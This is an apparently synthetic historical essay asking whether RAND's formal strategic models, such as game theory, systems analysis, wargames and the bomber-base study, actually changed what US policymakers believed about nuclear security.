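# Did formal strategic models change what policymakers believed about security?

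## What would show that a model changed a policymaker's mind?

A formal strategic model is an explicit representation of a conflict, with stated actors, options and rules or equations. Analysts use it to work out what would follow from a choice, such as how many bombers would survive a surprise attack or what a rival would do if a government backed down. The United States government began paying for such models in quantity in the late 1940s, when nuclear weapons had made the next war look unlike any past one. The spending continued, and *Models, Data, And War*, a 1980 critique by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, cites a Defense Department estimate of about a quarter of a billion dollars a year for its quantitative studies.

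Many modelers said that their work had changed policy, a claim repeated in a familiar version of Cold War history. It is harder to tell whether the models changed what officials believed, because beliefs leave little evidence and historians can easily misread what they find.

### RAND and its sponsor

Most of the early claims concern the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California. It was the idea of General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces in the Second World War. According to *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997), Arnold thought scientists had done a great deal for American air power and worried that they would stop working with the services and industry once the war was over. He wanted scientific planning to start years before any particular weapon was developed. In October 1945 he met Edward Bowles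 of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three men from the Douglas Aircraft Company. Bowles and two of the Douglas men had used mathematics during the war to improve the B-29 bombing campaigns.

Project RAND began that December, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. By March 1946 it was a separate division of Douglas, working under an Air Forces contract for "independent objective analyses". Housing the Air Force's advisers gave Douglas, an aircraft maker, an obvious conflict of interest, and its managers came to fear that this would cost them aircraft orders. In May 1948 RAND became an independent non-profit. The Ford Foundation lent it money and guaranteed a bank loan, which together gave it $1 million in operating capital, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable. The Air Force remained its main source of funds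 until 1962.

RAND's founders gave its analysts ready access to senior officers and let them choose most of their own subjects, according to RAND's fiftieth-anniversary essays of 1996. The Air Force came to depend on the analysts. In the early 1960s, when Congress pressed the Air Force to spend less on consultants, the Secretary of the Air Force tried to tighten control over RAND. RAND's president replied that the only alternative to RAND's terms was to shut it down. The Secretary's deputy complained of "a gun at our head" but gave way.

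A sponsor can value an adviser and still reject the advice. Hounshell describes RAND's first large study, led by the mathematician Edwin Paxson, which compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. Paxson's team looked for the most damage per dollar in a single-strike campaign and ended up with a huge fleet of cheap bombers of Second World War type. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, had hoped for a much faster and more advanced aircraft, and they hated the result. They also had good reason to doubt it, because the team had ignored how little bomb material the country had. After a second disappointment, a study of air defence, RAND gave up on a general theory of air war and turned to narrower problems. One of these, where to base the bombers, led to its most famous study.

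Hounshell complains that historians have judged all of RAND by that one study, which he likens to describing an elephant from its tail. People tend to remember the cases where somebody claimed success, so a fair count of the models' influence would have to include Paxson's.

### What the models take in and give out

Game theory is the mathematics of choices in which each side's best action depends on what the other does. The analyst specifies the players, their options and how much each player values every outcome, then works out what rational players would choose.

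Systems analysis is RAND's method of comparing whole military systems by cost and by effect against an enemy who responds. The analyst starts with prices, performance figures, an objective and assumptions about the enemy, and uses them to rank the alternatives. Often a large part of the work is an exchange model, which calculates what survives when two sides fire nuclear weapons at each other. Its inputs are the weapons, their accuracy and reliability, and the targets. In the simplest case, one side fires one missile at each of 200 silos, each missile has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its silo, and about 60 silos survive. The analyst can then do the same calculation for the reply, with those 60 missiles aimed at cities.

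In a wargame, human players on opposing sides begin from a set situation, make decisions under rules and face the consequences. The result is a sequence of moves that depends partly on the players' judgement and may differ each time. In a scenario exercise, participants read an account of how events could unfold and discuss what they would do. Often there is no opposing side, in which case it is usually called a tabletop exercise.

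Historians may find it easier to trace the influence of an exchange model than that of a game, because they can recognise the model's numbers if an official repeats them in a memo. An evening spent playing the Soviet leadership may affect a person more deeply but leave no written record.

### Attention, vocabulary, belief and decision

Suppose an analyst shows a defence minister a calculation in which a surprise attack sinks most of the country's missile submarines in port. Her belief has changed if she used to think the submarines in port were safe and now thinks they are not. This is narrower than a change in her attention, vocabulary or decisions. She may ask the navy for monthly reports on its harbours, use the term "second-strike force" in speeches to mean the weapons that would survive such an attack and could retaliate, or order more submarines to sea.

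Any of these can happen without the others. She may have feared for the harbours for years and welcomed a study that supported her view. The calculation may have convinced her, but the treasury refused the money. Or a speechwriter may have liked the phrase.

President Richard Nixon signed arms agreements that enshrined an idea he rejected. Gavin (2019), in *Rethinking the Bomb*, quotes the historian James Cameron on Nixon's dislike of mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike. Nixon thought its logic defeatist and naive, but someone who inferred his beliefs from the treaties would conclude that he accepted it.

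Gavin separates four histories of American nuclear policy that writers tend to run together: the ideas of civilian strategists; the public declarations of governments; the operational history of weapons, deployments and war plans; and what presidents thought. The strategists' ideas and the public declarations often bear little resemblance to the operational history. Gavin considers what presidents thought the most important of the four and the most obscure. He thinks the story that brilliant strategists transformed policy is overstated at best, and he cites the historian Bruce Kuklick's harsher verdict that their ideas "had little causal impact".

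Szalai (2014), in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, a doctoral thesis on RAND's nuclear ideas, allows that an audience may accept an idea "either as an internalized belief or as a strategic tool". He argues that RAND's ideas lasted more because they could support a story that sounded scientific and rational than because they matched reality. An idea accepted purely as a tool can still shape budgets and doctrine without changing anyone's beliefs.

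### Deciding, reframing and justifying

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of how governments use research, distinguished between officials using research to make a decision, to reframe a problem, and to justify a position they already hold.

In the first use, the one most people picture, a study supplies a missing fact and an official uses it to make a pending decision. Weiss called the expectation that commissioned research would work this way "wildly optimistic". AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* explains that she thought too many conditions had to be met at once. The decision must be well defined, the people responsible must have the authority to make it, and the issue must depend at least partly on information. The findings must be clear and well supported, arrive while the officials are still considering the question, and conflict with no strong political interest.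 Weiss thought direct effects did occur, usually on narrow, low-level decisions.

Weiss considered reframing more common. Carrie Conaway, a former Massachusetts education official, quotes her observation that people in government turn to studies mainly "to orient themselves to problems", and less often to find the answer. Concepts come into general use over years, often detached from any particular study. The minister might never recall the submarine calculation and still have come to think of a navy's strength as what is left after an attack. That is a belief change, possibly a large one, and it is very hard to trace to a source. Weiss recognized that the change could be for the worse, since wrong and oversimplified ideas spread the same way, and she suggested the word "endarkenment" for the result.

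Officials who cite a study to justify a view they already hold have not changed their minds. Scholars often call this symbolic use. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes the policy scholar William Gormley's judgement that officials who use scientific information more often reinforce a prior opinion than convert to a new one, and agrees with him. It also notes, in defence of the practice, that once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find the evidence harder to ignore. A study cited only to support a minister's existing view might therefore persuade someone else.

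According to the same report, real cases are hard to sort into these types because researchers cannot observe what an official thinks, and officials themselves probably cannot say precisely how they used a piece of knowledge.

### Grades of evidence

The best evidence that an official changed their mind is a document from the time that states their new view, preferably alongside an earlier one that states the old view. Historians rarely find stronger evidence than, for example, a minister writing in March that the fleet was safe, then telling a colleague privately in June that a calculation had shown it was not.

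Even such documents can mislead, because officials write for an audience. Gavin points out that public statements on nuclear strategy were often signals to allies, enemies and voters, and did not necessarily match operational policy. Secret papers can mislead too, because presidents contradicted themselves or vented in private. Nixon, for example, talked loosely about using nuclear weapons but mostly acted carefully. Many of the relevant documents are still secret or heavily redacted, so a memo that has been released may be unrepresentative.

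An official's later recollection is weaker evidence. The official now knows how things turned out, has a reputation to protect, and may honestly misremember the earlier view. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, gives an example in one of RAND's anniversary essays. In the 1980s some RAND researchers argued that precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones against many strategic targets. Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force devoted to long-range nuclear attack, repeatedly rebuffed them. Builder reports that a former head of the command had recently "confided" that he had been wrong. The commander probably did change his mind, but Builder does not name him, and the story flatters Builder's own institution. The 1991 air war against Iraq, in which Builder says the researchers saw their vision realised, also took place between the rejection and the admission. The war looks like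 a better explanation for the change than the researchers' argument, which the commander had already heard and rejected.

A modeller's own claim is weaker evidence than recollection. RAND's *Our History* credits the institute with theories of deterrence that "helped forestall the use of nuclear weapons", and Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense*, the memoir of an Air Force general and analyst, includes the statement that one of his studies "led to a shift in policy". Such people have an interest in the answer and see only part of the process. They know what was in the briefing and what the government did afterwards, but seldom what else the official was considering that week. Still, a modeller may be the only witness who will talk, and a claim that names a meeting and a date gives a historian something to check. Some claims are also modest. The RAND mathematician John Williams said in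 1962 that RAND's general contribution was to create a background that would help the nation "to leap forward when it was ready to leap", which is close to what Weiss meant by reframing.

The weakest evidence that a study influenced policymakers is timing alone, such as a policy change the year after the study appeared. The causation can easily run the other way, because officials who already lean towards a change are the ones likely to commission a study of it.

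### Would the official have got there anyway?

Good evidence that an official changed her mind after seeing a model does not show whether the model was needed. The origin of the American intercontinental missile illustrates the difficulty, although the RAND report involved was a technical assessment, not a model of a conflict. In February 1954 RAND's Bruno Augenstein argued that hydrogen bombs would soon be powerful and compact enough to make even an inaccurate long-range missile worth having. Soon after, a Defense Department panel, the Teapot Committee, made recommendations that mirrored his, and the Air Force went ahead. Augenstein himself says in the anniversary volume that the two reports prompted the programme. Hounshell also gives the RAND report an important role.

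RAND had briefed the committee in 1953, so it may well have persuaded the members. But Augenstein's study based its conclusion on data about the bomb, and the committee's chairman, John von Neumann, was a mathematician who had worked on nuclear weapons himself. People with the same data could have reached the same view without RAND. A record of what the members thought before the briefing would distinguish between these explanations. Without one, it helps to know whether officials who never saw the study changed their views at the same time, and whether new intelligence or a new superior arrived in the same months. The study may also have led the members to a view a year or two earlier than they would have reached it anyway.

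Defence is where analysis ought to do best by any of these tests. Weiss was writing about social research, often on questions where people disagree about the goal. Schlesinger (1967), who later became secretary of defense, thought in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process* that the Defense Department's structure had made systems analysis relatively easy to introduce, and expected more trouble in civilian agencies. Hoag (1968), in *Defense Economics in Action in America*, assumed that defence intellectuals had "significantly influenced" military policy and set out to explain how.

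*The influence of analysis on U.S. defense policy* (DeLeon, 1985), which RAND itself published, reviewed several national security cases and concluded that the decisions were, on closer examination, "much less influenced by prior analysis than was initially thought". The cases had appeared to fit the usual optimistic view that defence questions seem to suit objective, usually numerical analysis, and that this analysis seems to carry more weight in later decisions than it does in social policy.

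RAND papers were informal and did not need rigorous peer review. But RAND had good reason to advertise its influence, so a finding of this kind published by RAND itself deserves more trust than another success story would. DeLeon's conclusion is about decisions, however. If the submarine calculation convinced the minister but the treasury refused the money, the study would count as a failure by his measure, even though it had changed her mind.

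## Did game theory shape nuclear policy?

Game theory has a bigger reputation for shaping nuclear policy than any other formal model. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, quotes the historian Lawrence Freedman, who called game theory the formal strategists' "exemplary methodology" and the economist Thomas Schelling the exemplary strategist. In 2005 Schelling shared a Nobel prize for "game-theory analysis" of conflict and cooperation.

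People who say game theory shaped nuclear policy tend to lump together the mathematics of game theory, which RAND backed heavily in its early years, and Schelling's writing on threats, fear and bargaining, which used very little of that mathematics. It is hard to find a senior official whose beliefs about nuclear weapons the mathematics changed. Schelling's writing did reach officials, and some of its vocabulary is still in use.

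### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Suppose a raider can attack an airbase worth 3 points or a depot worth 1, and the defender has enough guns to protect only one of them. An attack on the protected site gains nothing. The raider gains 1 by attacking the depot if the defender always guards the airbase, or 3 by attacking the airbase if the defender always guards the depot.

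The defender does best by choosing at random which site to guard, picking the airbase three times in four. The raider then gains 0.75 on average whichever site he attacks. The raider can guarantee the same average by attacking the airbase at random one time in four. Mathematicians call this a minimax solution because it minimises the defender's maximum expected loss.

In the talk *Games and Simulations*, RAND analyst Dalkey (1964) recalled why this had looked so promising. The defender does not have to guess what the enemy is thinking, and can only gain if the enemy plays badly. The defender could even announce the odds of each of his choices in advance without losing anything.

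The enthusiasm "died down rather quickly", partly because any game with interesting military content turned out to be far too hard to solve. Games in which both sides could attack and defend looked hopeless even with the most powerful computers. The other reason was that nuclear war is not zero-sum, since both sides can lose disastrously. The available solutions for non-zero-sum games usually required some cooperation between the players, which seemed an odd assumption about a war. Work on military applications shrank to "a trickle". Dalkey thought the remaining work worthwhile, but it mostly dealt with tactical problems, such as when to fire in a duel between missiles.

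The airbase example also started with the values 3 and 1. A planner deciding whether to buy more guns or a second airbase would first have to decide what an airbase was worth, and the mathematics would not help him do that.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model for a contest that is not zero-sum. In the original story, the police question two prisoners separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The nuclear version replaces confessing with striking first. In the table below, A's payoff comes first in each cell, and *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack.

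| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 1, 1 | −*h*, *h* |
| **A strikes** | *h*, −*h* | 0, 0 |

Suppose both governments put *h* at 1.5, so that they prefer a successful surprise attack to peace. If B holds, A gets 1.5 by striking and 1 by holding. If B strikes, A gets 0 by striking back at once and −1.5 by holding. A should therefore strike whatever it expects B to do, and B should do the same. Both then get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had held.

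If they instead put *h* at 0.4, because even a war that begins well would be a catastrophe, A should strike only if it expects B to strike. If each expects the other to hold, both hold. Changing *h* alone has changed the advice from war to peace, and *h* is a judgement about how bad a nuclear war would be.

In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, Field (2014) writes that John von Neumann, who co-wrote the founding book on game theory, saw the standoff with the Soviet Union as a prisoner's dilemma and concluded that the only defensible policy was to attack immediately. Field thinks von Neumann had the theory right, provided that each side cares only about itself and a first strike has some chance of disarming the enemy. Since neither government struck, Field concludes that the theory was good at "justifying policies that weren't pursued and explaining events that didn't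 happen".

Field's conditions look too weak. Even a perfectly selfish leader may prefer peace if he expects to lose New York and Chicago in retaliation, in which case *h* is below 1 and the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. This makes the theory even less useful to a planner, who has to know whether the leader would prefer peace before he can tell which game he is in.

Field also shows that preventive war had serious support in Washington from people who reached that view without game theory. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946, before anyone had formulated the prisoner's dilemma, that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make nuclear weapons. In May 1954 a study group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended that the country consider "deliberately precipitating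 war" with the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower refused, and that autumn he approved a policy paper rejecting preventive war. Preventive war was the one clear instruction that a leading game theorist drew from the theory, and the government decided against it.

In 1964 Dalkey modelled the choice between aiming at an enemy's weapons and aiming at its cities. In a simple table, aiming at cities was never worse for either side, so both would do it and both would be destroyed. He complained that such results gave no guidance on what to do if deterrence failed. He then changed the payoffs, assuming that each side would mind further damage more as it approached disaster. With these payoffs, both sides did best by aiming 37.5 per cent of their forces at weapons, and neither suffered critical damage. Dalkey warned that his payoffs were probably a vast oversimplification of what nations want, and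 an official who disliked either answer could have got the other by asking for different payoffs.

### What the strategists said about it

In 1964 Schelling reviewed *Strategy and Conscience*, in which the mathematician Anatol Rapoport attacked the nuclear strategists and their reasoning. Schelling summed up one of the book's arguments as "game theory is to blame" and replied that this was "not a bad guess" but wrong. Wilson cites similar verdicts from people with no need to defend Schelling. Martin Shubik, a pioneer of game theory, reviewed Schelling's best-known book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, in 1961 and found little evidence that Schelling had used the formal theory. Barry O'Neill, a game theorist who works on international relations, calls the theory's influence on nuclear strategy a "myth".

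In 1964 Schelling had an obvious motive for playing down game theory, because critics used the name as a term of abuse. By 2005 he had a motive to play it up, but he still said that the committee had given most emphasis to two publications he wrote "before I knew any game theory". That makes him a fairly good witness. He had been less consistent in 1960. Field points out that he presented *The Strategy of Conflict* as a contribution to the theory of games, while admitting inside it that the theory's promise in international strategy was "so far unfulfilled". Readers who trusted the preface would have taken the book for a work of game theory, an impression he spent the next fifty years correcting.

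### The arms control agency's mathematicians

The most ambitious attempt to apply game theory to nuclear diplomacy came in the mid-1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton, to study negotiation with the Soviet Union. Von Neumann's co-author Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn helped assemble a team that included Michael Maschler, Richard Stearns and four future Nobel laureates, among them Robert Aumann.

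The publisher's summary of the collected reports by Aumann and his colleagues describes the task as gradual disarmament in which neither side knows what a given agreement would be worth to it. Negotiators meet repeatedly, so each proposal may give the other side a hint about what the proposer knows.

The raider example can illustrate the central result. Suppose there are now two depots and only one has anything in it. The raider knows which, but the defender thinks each is equally likely to be the full one. The defender can guard one depot each night, and in the morning he learns where the raider went but not what the raider found. If the raider goes to the full depot every night, the defender soon works out which it is and guards it, and the raider gets nothing from then on. If the raider ignores what he knows and picks a depot at random each night, it is unguarded half the time and full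 half the time, so he can keep succeeding one night in four, which is the best he can do in the long run.

Sorin explains the general theorem in *Reviews and Comments*. An informed player may do best by revealing all, part or none of what he knows, depending on the game, and Aumann and Maschler showed how to calculate which. Over *n* rounds, his average gain can exceed the long-run figure by at most a constant divided by the square root of *n*. In games that are not zero-sum, they found cases where both sides would gain from cooperating but could not, because neither had enough information or trust to rule out cheating, a problem that arms negotiators in Geneva probably already understood.

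The team delivered its reports between 1966 and 1968, but they remained unpublished until 1995. They were so scarce that Sorin, who learned of them in 1978, had to get three from a colleague. He credits them with founding a field of research. The prize committee quoted in INFORMS's *Michael B. Maschler* said the theory had "profoundly influenced economic thinking". Neither Sorin nor the committee mentions a negotiator who used it. Both were writing for mathematicians and might not have known of one, but there is currently no good reason to think the reports affected the talks.

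According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, military funding mattered a good deal in game theory's early development, but the historian Paul Erickson was more interested in how the theory later connected psychology, conflict resolution and evolutionary biology. The theory the military funded seems to have mostly changed the minds of other academics.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

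In early 1958 Schelling, a Yale economist on leave in London, wrote a paper that begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same thing. Schelling thought the superpowers could get into a nuclear war this way even though neither wanted one.

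His first model used the table above, with *h* between 0 and 1, so that both sides preferred peace to any war. He then added a probability *q* that the other side would attack against its own better judgement. Holding gives A an expected payoff of 1 − *q* − *hq*, and striking gives it *h*(1 − *q*). Striking is better when *q* exceeds 1 − *h*.

If a surprise attack is worth 0.4, A should hold unless it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60 per cent. If a surprise attack is worth 0.9, the threshold is only 10 per cent, so A should strike if a rumour leads it to put the chance at 12 per cent. B can do the same arithmetic and see that A is about to strike, which gives B an overwhelming reason to strike first, even though both sides would prefer peace.

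Secure forces break the loop by reducing *h*. If most of each side's missiles would survive a first strike, a side gains very little from a surprise attack and loses very little by holding back, so *h* falls towards 0 and the threshold rises towards 100 per cent. Strategists came to call this crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war.

Wilson shows that Schelling was disappointed with his first model because the two sides' fears did not build on each other gradually: nothing happened below a threshold, and both sides attacked above it. Halfway through the paper, he dropped the game and built a second model around radar. A more sensitive warning system catches more real attacks but also mistakes more seagulls for bombers. A government that is more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake,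 so the other government has more to fear.

Suppose a crisis adds 4 percentage points to the chance that A attacks by mistake. If each side responds to every extra point of danger from the other by accepting half a point more risk that it will attack by mistake itself, B adds 2 points, A adds 1 in reply, B adds half a point, and so on. The increases settle at about 5.3 points for A and 2.7 for B. If each side responds with 1.2 points instead, B adds 4.8, A adds 5.8, B adds 6.9, and the steps keep growing. The first shock is multiplied by 1/(1 − *r*) when *r*, the product of the two response rates, is below 1. If *r* is 1 or more, the increases never settle.

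A side whose missiles can survive an attack does not need to act on a doubtful warning. At a response rate of 0.1, the original 4 points would grow to only 4.04. But Schelling did not make this argument in his first paper. He seems to have known little about secure forces, and he suggested that both sides scrap their warning systems, the opposite of what RAND's strategists recommended. He moved to RAND late that summer. By December he was writing that deterrence was stable when neither side "in striking first can destroy the other's ability to strike back".

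Senior officials had recognized without Schelling's help that a false alarm could start a war. In April 1958, the month of Schelling's first draft, the head of Strategic Air Command briefed the National Security Council on a plan to launch bombers on warning and recall them if the alarm was false. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and start the war themselves. That same month, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described two bomber fleets meeting over the Arctic, with each side convinced that the other had attacked. Neither Dulles nor Gromyko is likely to have seen Schelling's draft, which had only just begun to circulate at RAND.

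### Where "stability" came from

Wilson mainly argues that Schelling got the idea of stability from macroeconomics. In the 1940s Schelling trained as a Keynesian economist, building models in which national income and spending adjusted to each other. Extra spending raises income, which leads to more spending, and the process settles down only if each round is smaller than the last. Economists call the total effect the multiplier, and its formula has the same form as the radar model's. In 1946 Schelling wrote that an economic system without a finite multiplier was "explosive". In 1958 he called his model of surprise attack a "multiplier" system, "stable or explosive" depending on the numbers.

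The resemblance to Keynes is striking, although Schelling never accepted the connection, even when Wilson asked him about it. Schelling also borrowed an assumption from an old model of two competing firms, in which each side expects the other to stay as it is. At least one physicist was writing about "stable" nuclear arrangements by 1956. The case against game theory does not depend on the connection to Keynes, because Schelling wrote in the paper that his game had failed to produce the effect he wanted, and the famous result comes from the model he replaced it with.

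The spread of the word "stability" is unusually well documented because Wilson read the working notes of Albert Wohlstetter, RAND's best-known advocate of protecting the bomber force. In November 1957 Wohlstetter told military visitors that owning nuclear weapons did not automatically produce a balance of terror. In May 1958, the month after Schelling's draft circulated, he warned against optimism about the "stability" of that balance. In September he pencilled into an essay that it took ingenuity and realism to devise "a stable equilibrium". William Kaufmann, Bernard Brodie and Henry Kissinger had not used the idea in their earlier writing on deterrence, but all three had adopted it by 1960.

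Wohlstetter had been recommending protected bombers for years before he started calling them stabilising. Schelling mostly gave him a new way to describe the policy, and perhaps the idea that deterrence, once stable, could stay that way. Wohlstetter's notes suggest that the strategists had the policy first and attached the concept of stability to it later, although political scientists such as Robert Jervis have treated stability as something the strategists deduced from the vulnerability of nuclear forces.

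### The Berlin paper

Schelling's best chance to change a president's mind came in 1961. In June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Western powers leave West Berlin, which they could not hold for long with conventional forces. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, asked several outside consultants what nuclear weapons could contribute.

Schelling replied in early July with a classified paper, "Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis". He applied an idea he had developed at RAND two years earlier, the threat that leaves something to chance. A president cannot believably threaten to start a suicidal war on purpose, but he can take steps that make one more likely to start by accident, and an opponent may back down to reduce the danger. Schelling advised that if Kennedy used nuclear weapons at all, he should make a "selective and threatening use" of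 them to show Soviet leaders how close general war had come. Wilson thinks Schelling could recommend this because he believed, like a Keynesian economist, that a stable system could absorb a shock.

Later that month, Bundy put the paper in the weekend reading that Kennedy took to his family's house at Hyannis Port. Few claims of influence come with a named document, a date and a named reader. But the paper's inclusion does not show whether Kennedy read it, what he had thought before, or whether his views changed after that weekend.

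Kennedy also had other material to read. A *Memorandum for the President* (1961) dated 21 July came with a chronology of how officials had drafted a diplomatic note, a selection of intelligence telegrams and a copy of a letter to the British prime minister. The first urgent matter in another memorandum of that day, *Berlin* (1961), was whether to let East Germans stamp papers on the access routes. Kennedy also received advice that contradicted Schelling's. Schelling wanted to use nuclear weapons as part of deterrence, but Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, argued in *Report by Dean Acheson* that using them over Berlin would "mark their failure as a deterrent".

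By October someone in the government was taking the option seriously. CIA's *Probable Soviet and Other Reactions to Certain US Military Measures* (1961) estimated how the Soviets and NATO would respond to American "selective use" of nuclear weapons in the crisis. The timing and the word "selective," which Schelling also used, are weak evidence of his influence, because officials had been looking for something between surrender and an all-out attack since well before his paper, and the word is an ordinary one.

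Field reports that the players in a wargame Schelling ran at Camp David that September, who included Bundy, were strikingly reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a small way. If Bundy learned anything about limited nuclear war from Schelling that year, he may have learned from the game the opposite of what the paper argued.

### The hotline and arms control

RAND Europe's *A focus on gaming for research*, a 2020 brochure, traces the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a 1961 RAND game. RAND Europe sells games, and the brochure, written almost sixty years later, does not name any official who took the idea back to Washington. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had already publicly called for a direct line in 1960. The governments agreed to one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. The game may well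 have helped some officials see the need, but those delays look like a better explanation for the decision. Even if the wargame did influence them, that would not show that anybody had used game theory.

Schelling has a better claim to have influenced thinking on arms control. In *The Future of Arms Control*, published in 1961, he started from the premise that war and military preparation are not zero-sum, so enemies can share interests. The idea comes from game theory, but it can be understood without solving a game. It led to an unfamiliar policy. If the aim was to remove the temptation to strike first, a larger number of well-protected missiles could be safer than a few exposed ones, whereas advocates of disarmament had wanted fewer weapons.

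In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling observed that thinking on arms control had changed widely within about a year, and he attributed much of the change to official attention to surprise attack. Governments had created that interest themselves. Eisenhower had proposed an East–West conference of experts on the subject, the Soviets agreed to it in July 1958, and RAND then supplied background papers and some of the American delegation. Schelling and his colleagues had a good answer to a question that diplomats were already asking.

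The vocabulary of these models was still in official use in 2010, when the Defense Department's review of nuclear policy praised arms reductions that supported "strategic stability through an assured second-strike capability". It is less clear that American governments believed the idea behind it. If both countries are safer when neither can disarm the other, the United States should have left Soviet submarines alone. Francis Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* describes recent archival work showing that, after the arms agreements of the 1970s, the United States spent heavily on tracking submarines and mobile missiles and on more accurate weapons. Soviet leaders doubted that their forces would remain able to survive a first strike.

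An official could believe in crisis stability and still want an advantage in case it failed. But the spending suggests that Schelling's doctrine had not persuaded the people who decided what to buy.

### Bombing North Vietnam

Some critics have blamed Schelling for the way the Johnson administration bombed North Vietnam, raising the pressure in steps and waiting for Hanoi to give in. In *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, published by History News Network, the historian Jeffrey Kimball notes that Schelling had recommended a similar approach in *The Strategy of Conflict*. In a 2005 *Slate* article, the journalist Fred Kaplan reported that John McNaughton, a friend of Schelling's at the Pentagon, had asked Schelling how to design a bombing campaign. According to Kaplan, Schelling thought the bombing would work within three weeks or not at all. It went on for more than three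 years, so even on this account officials ignored his most important advice.

They could also have got the idea elsewhere. Kimball quotes Kissinger calling in 1957 for military operations in phases, with a chance to settle at each stage. Perhaps more important, some of Johnson's advisers thought they had seen the method work. *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002) quotes the journalist Henry Brandon, who wrote that success in the Cuban missile crisis had turned "graduated response" into one of the "new wisdoms of the nuclear age". Brandon named Bundy and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, among its architects and "true believers". Both stayed on under Johnson and helped to plan the bombing. Living through the crisis seems more likely than a book to have convinced them. But Bundy had handled the Berlin paper the year before Cuba, and nobody can completely separate the two influences.

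Kimball makes a similar case about President Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that an opponent will give way to a leader who seems irrational enough to do anything. Schelling and others analysed this idea in the 1950s. But Kimball traces threats of excessive force back to a Hittite king in the second millennium BC, and argues that Nixon learned the method from watching Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Nixon said that Khrushchev's unpredictability "scared the hell out of people".

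### Describing policy that others made

Kaplan and Bruce Kuklick have drawn opposite conclusions from this history. Kaplan wrote in *The Wizards of Armageddon* that RAND's analysts had conditioned a generation of political and military leaders to think about the bomb the way the analysts did. Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* that the strategists mostly described and justified policies that other people had made for other reasons.

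Field describes an episode that fits Kuklick's argument. In June 1958 General Thomas White, the head of the Air Force, said he was "disturbed" by the fashion for restraint in planning nuclear war. RAND's civilians were then promoting counterforce, a strategy of attacking the enemy's weapons first and sparing its cities. Two years later White supported counterforce. Field finds no sign that anything written at RAND persuaded him. In the meantime, the Navy had developed the Polaris submarine, whose missiles were almost invulnerable but too inaccurate to hit much except cities. A strategy of sparing cities would need accurate bombers and land-based missiles, which belonged to the Air Force.

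## Did RAND's bomber-base study change Air Force policy?

People who think RAND changed American strategy usually start with its study of where the Air Force should keep its bombers. The study deserves much of its reputation. The analysts made specific recommendations, Air Force headquarters examined them, and within about a year the Air Force had begun to move away from the plan they had criticized. It is less clear that the analysts convinced Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the bombers, because SAC came to rely heavily on a method that RAND had rejected as far too expensive.

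Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a sympathetic collection of Albert Wohlstetter's writings, trace the study to May 1951. The Air Force had asked RAND how to base the Strategic Air Command overseas. Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, offered the problem to Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician, who at first thought it was a routine logistics question. A lot of money depended on the answer, because Congress had voted $3.5 billion for air bases at home and abroad in the 1952 fiscal year alone.

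### The plan before the study

Most of SAC's bombers were B-47s, jets that could fly about 1,750 nautical miles from base, drop their bombs and return without refuelling. Even the closest bases in the United States were 3,300 miles from Soviet industry. The study's final report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), usually called R-266, described the Air Force's plan for reaching these targets. In peacetime, the Air Force would keep about three-quarters of some 1,600 B-47s on 30 bases in the United States. When war began, it would move nearly all of them to about 70 bases overseas and fly repeated raids from there.

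The officers behind this plan thought the bases were vulnerable. They intended to spend over $3 billion on fighters and anti-aircraft guns, mainly to defend the overseas bases, and planned to fly bombers off American bases if radar gave enough warning. But they had made the plan when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs. They spread aircraft out overseas to protect them against ordinary explosives, and parked them close together at home to save on construction.

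In a 1968 letter that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter recalled that planners had seriously considered almost nothing except sabotage, conventional attack and the side effects of a strike on cities. He had judged them less harshly in his 1954 report, which is the better evidence. The belief that RAND could have changed was probably that the Air Force could defend its bases at a tolerable price, rather than that the bases were safe.

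### The four distances

Wohlstetter's team judged each base by its distance from the targets, from good points for entering Soviet airspace, from American supplies, and from the airfields where Soviet bombers would start. A base near the Soviet Union was close to the targets and entry points, but it was harder to supply and easier for Soviet bombers to attack. The team tried to estimate the cost of this trade-off.

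Reaching distant targets was expensive if bombers had to refuel in the air. A B-47 system with tankers cost three times as much at 3,600 miles as at the bomber's unrefuelled range, five times as much at 4,200 miles and ten times as much at 5,200, because each extra tanker added less range than the last. A base where bombers could land and refuel added only about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a wing.

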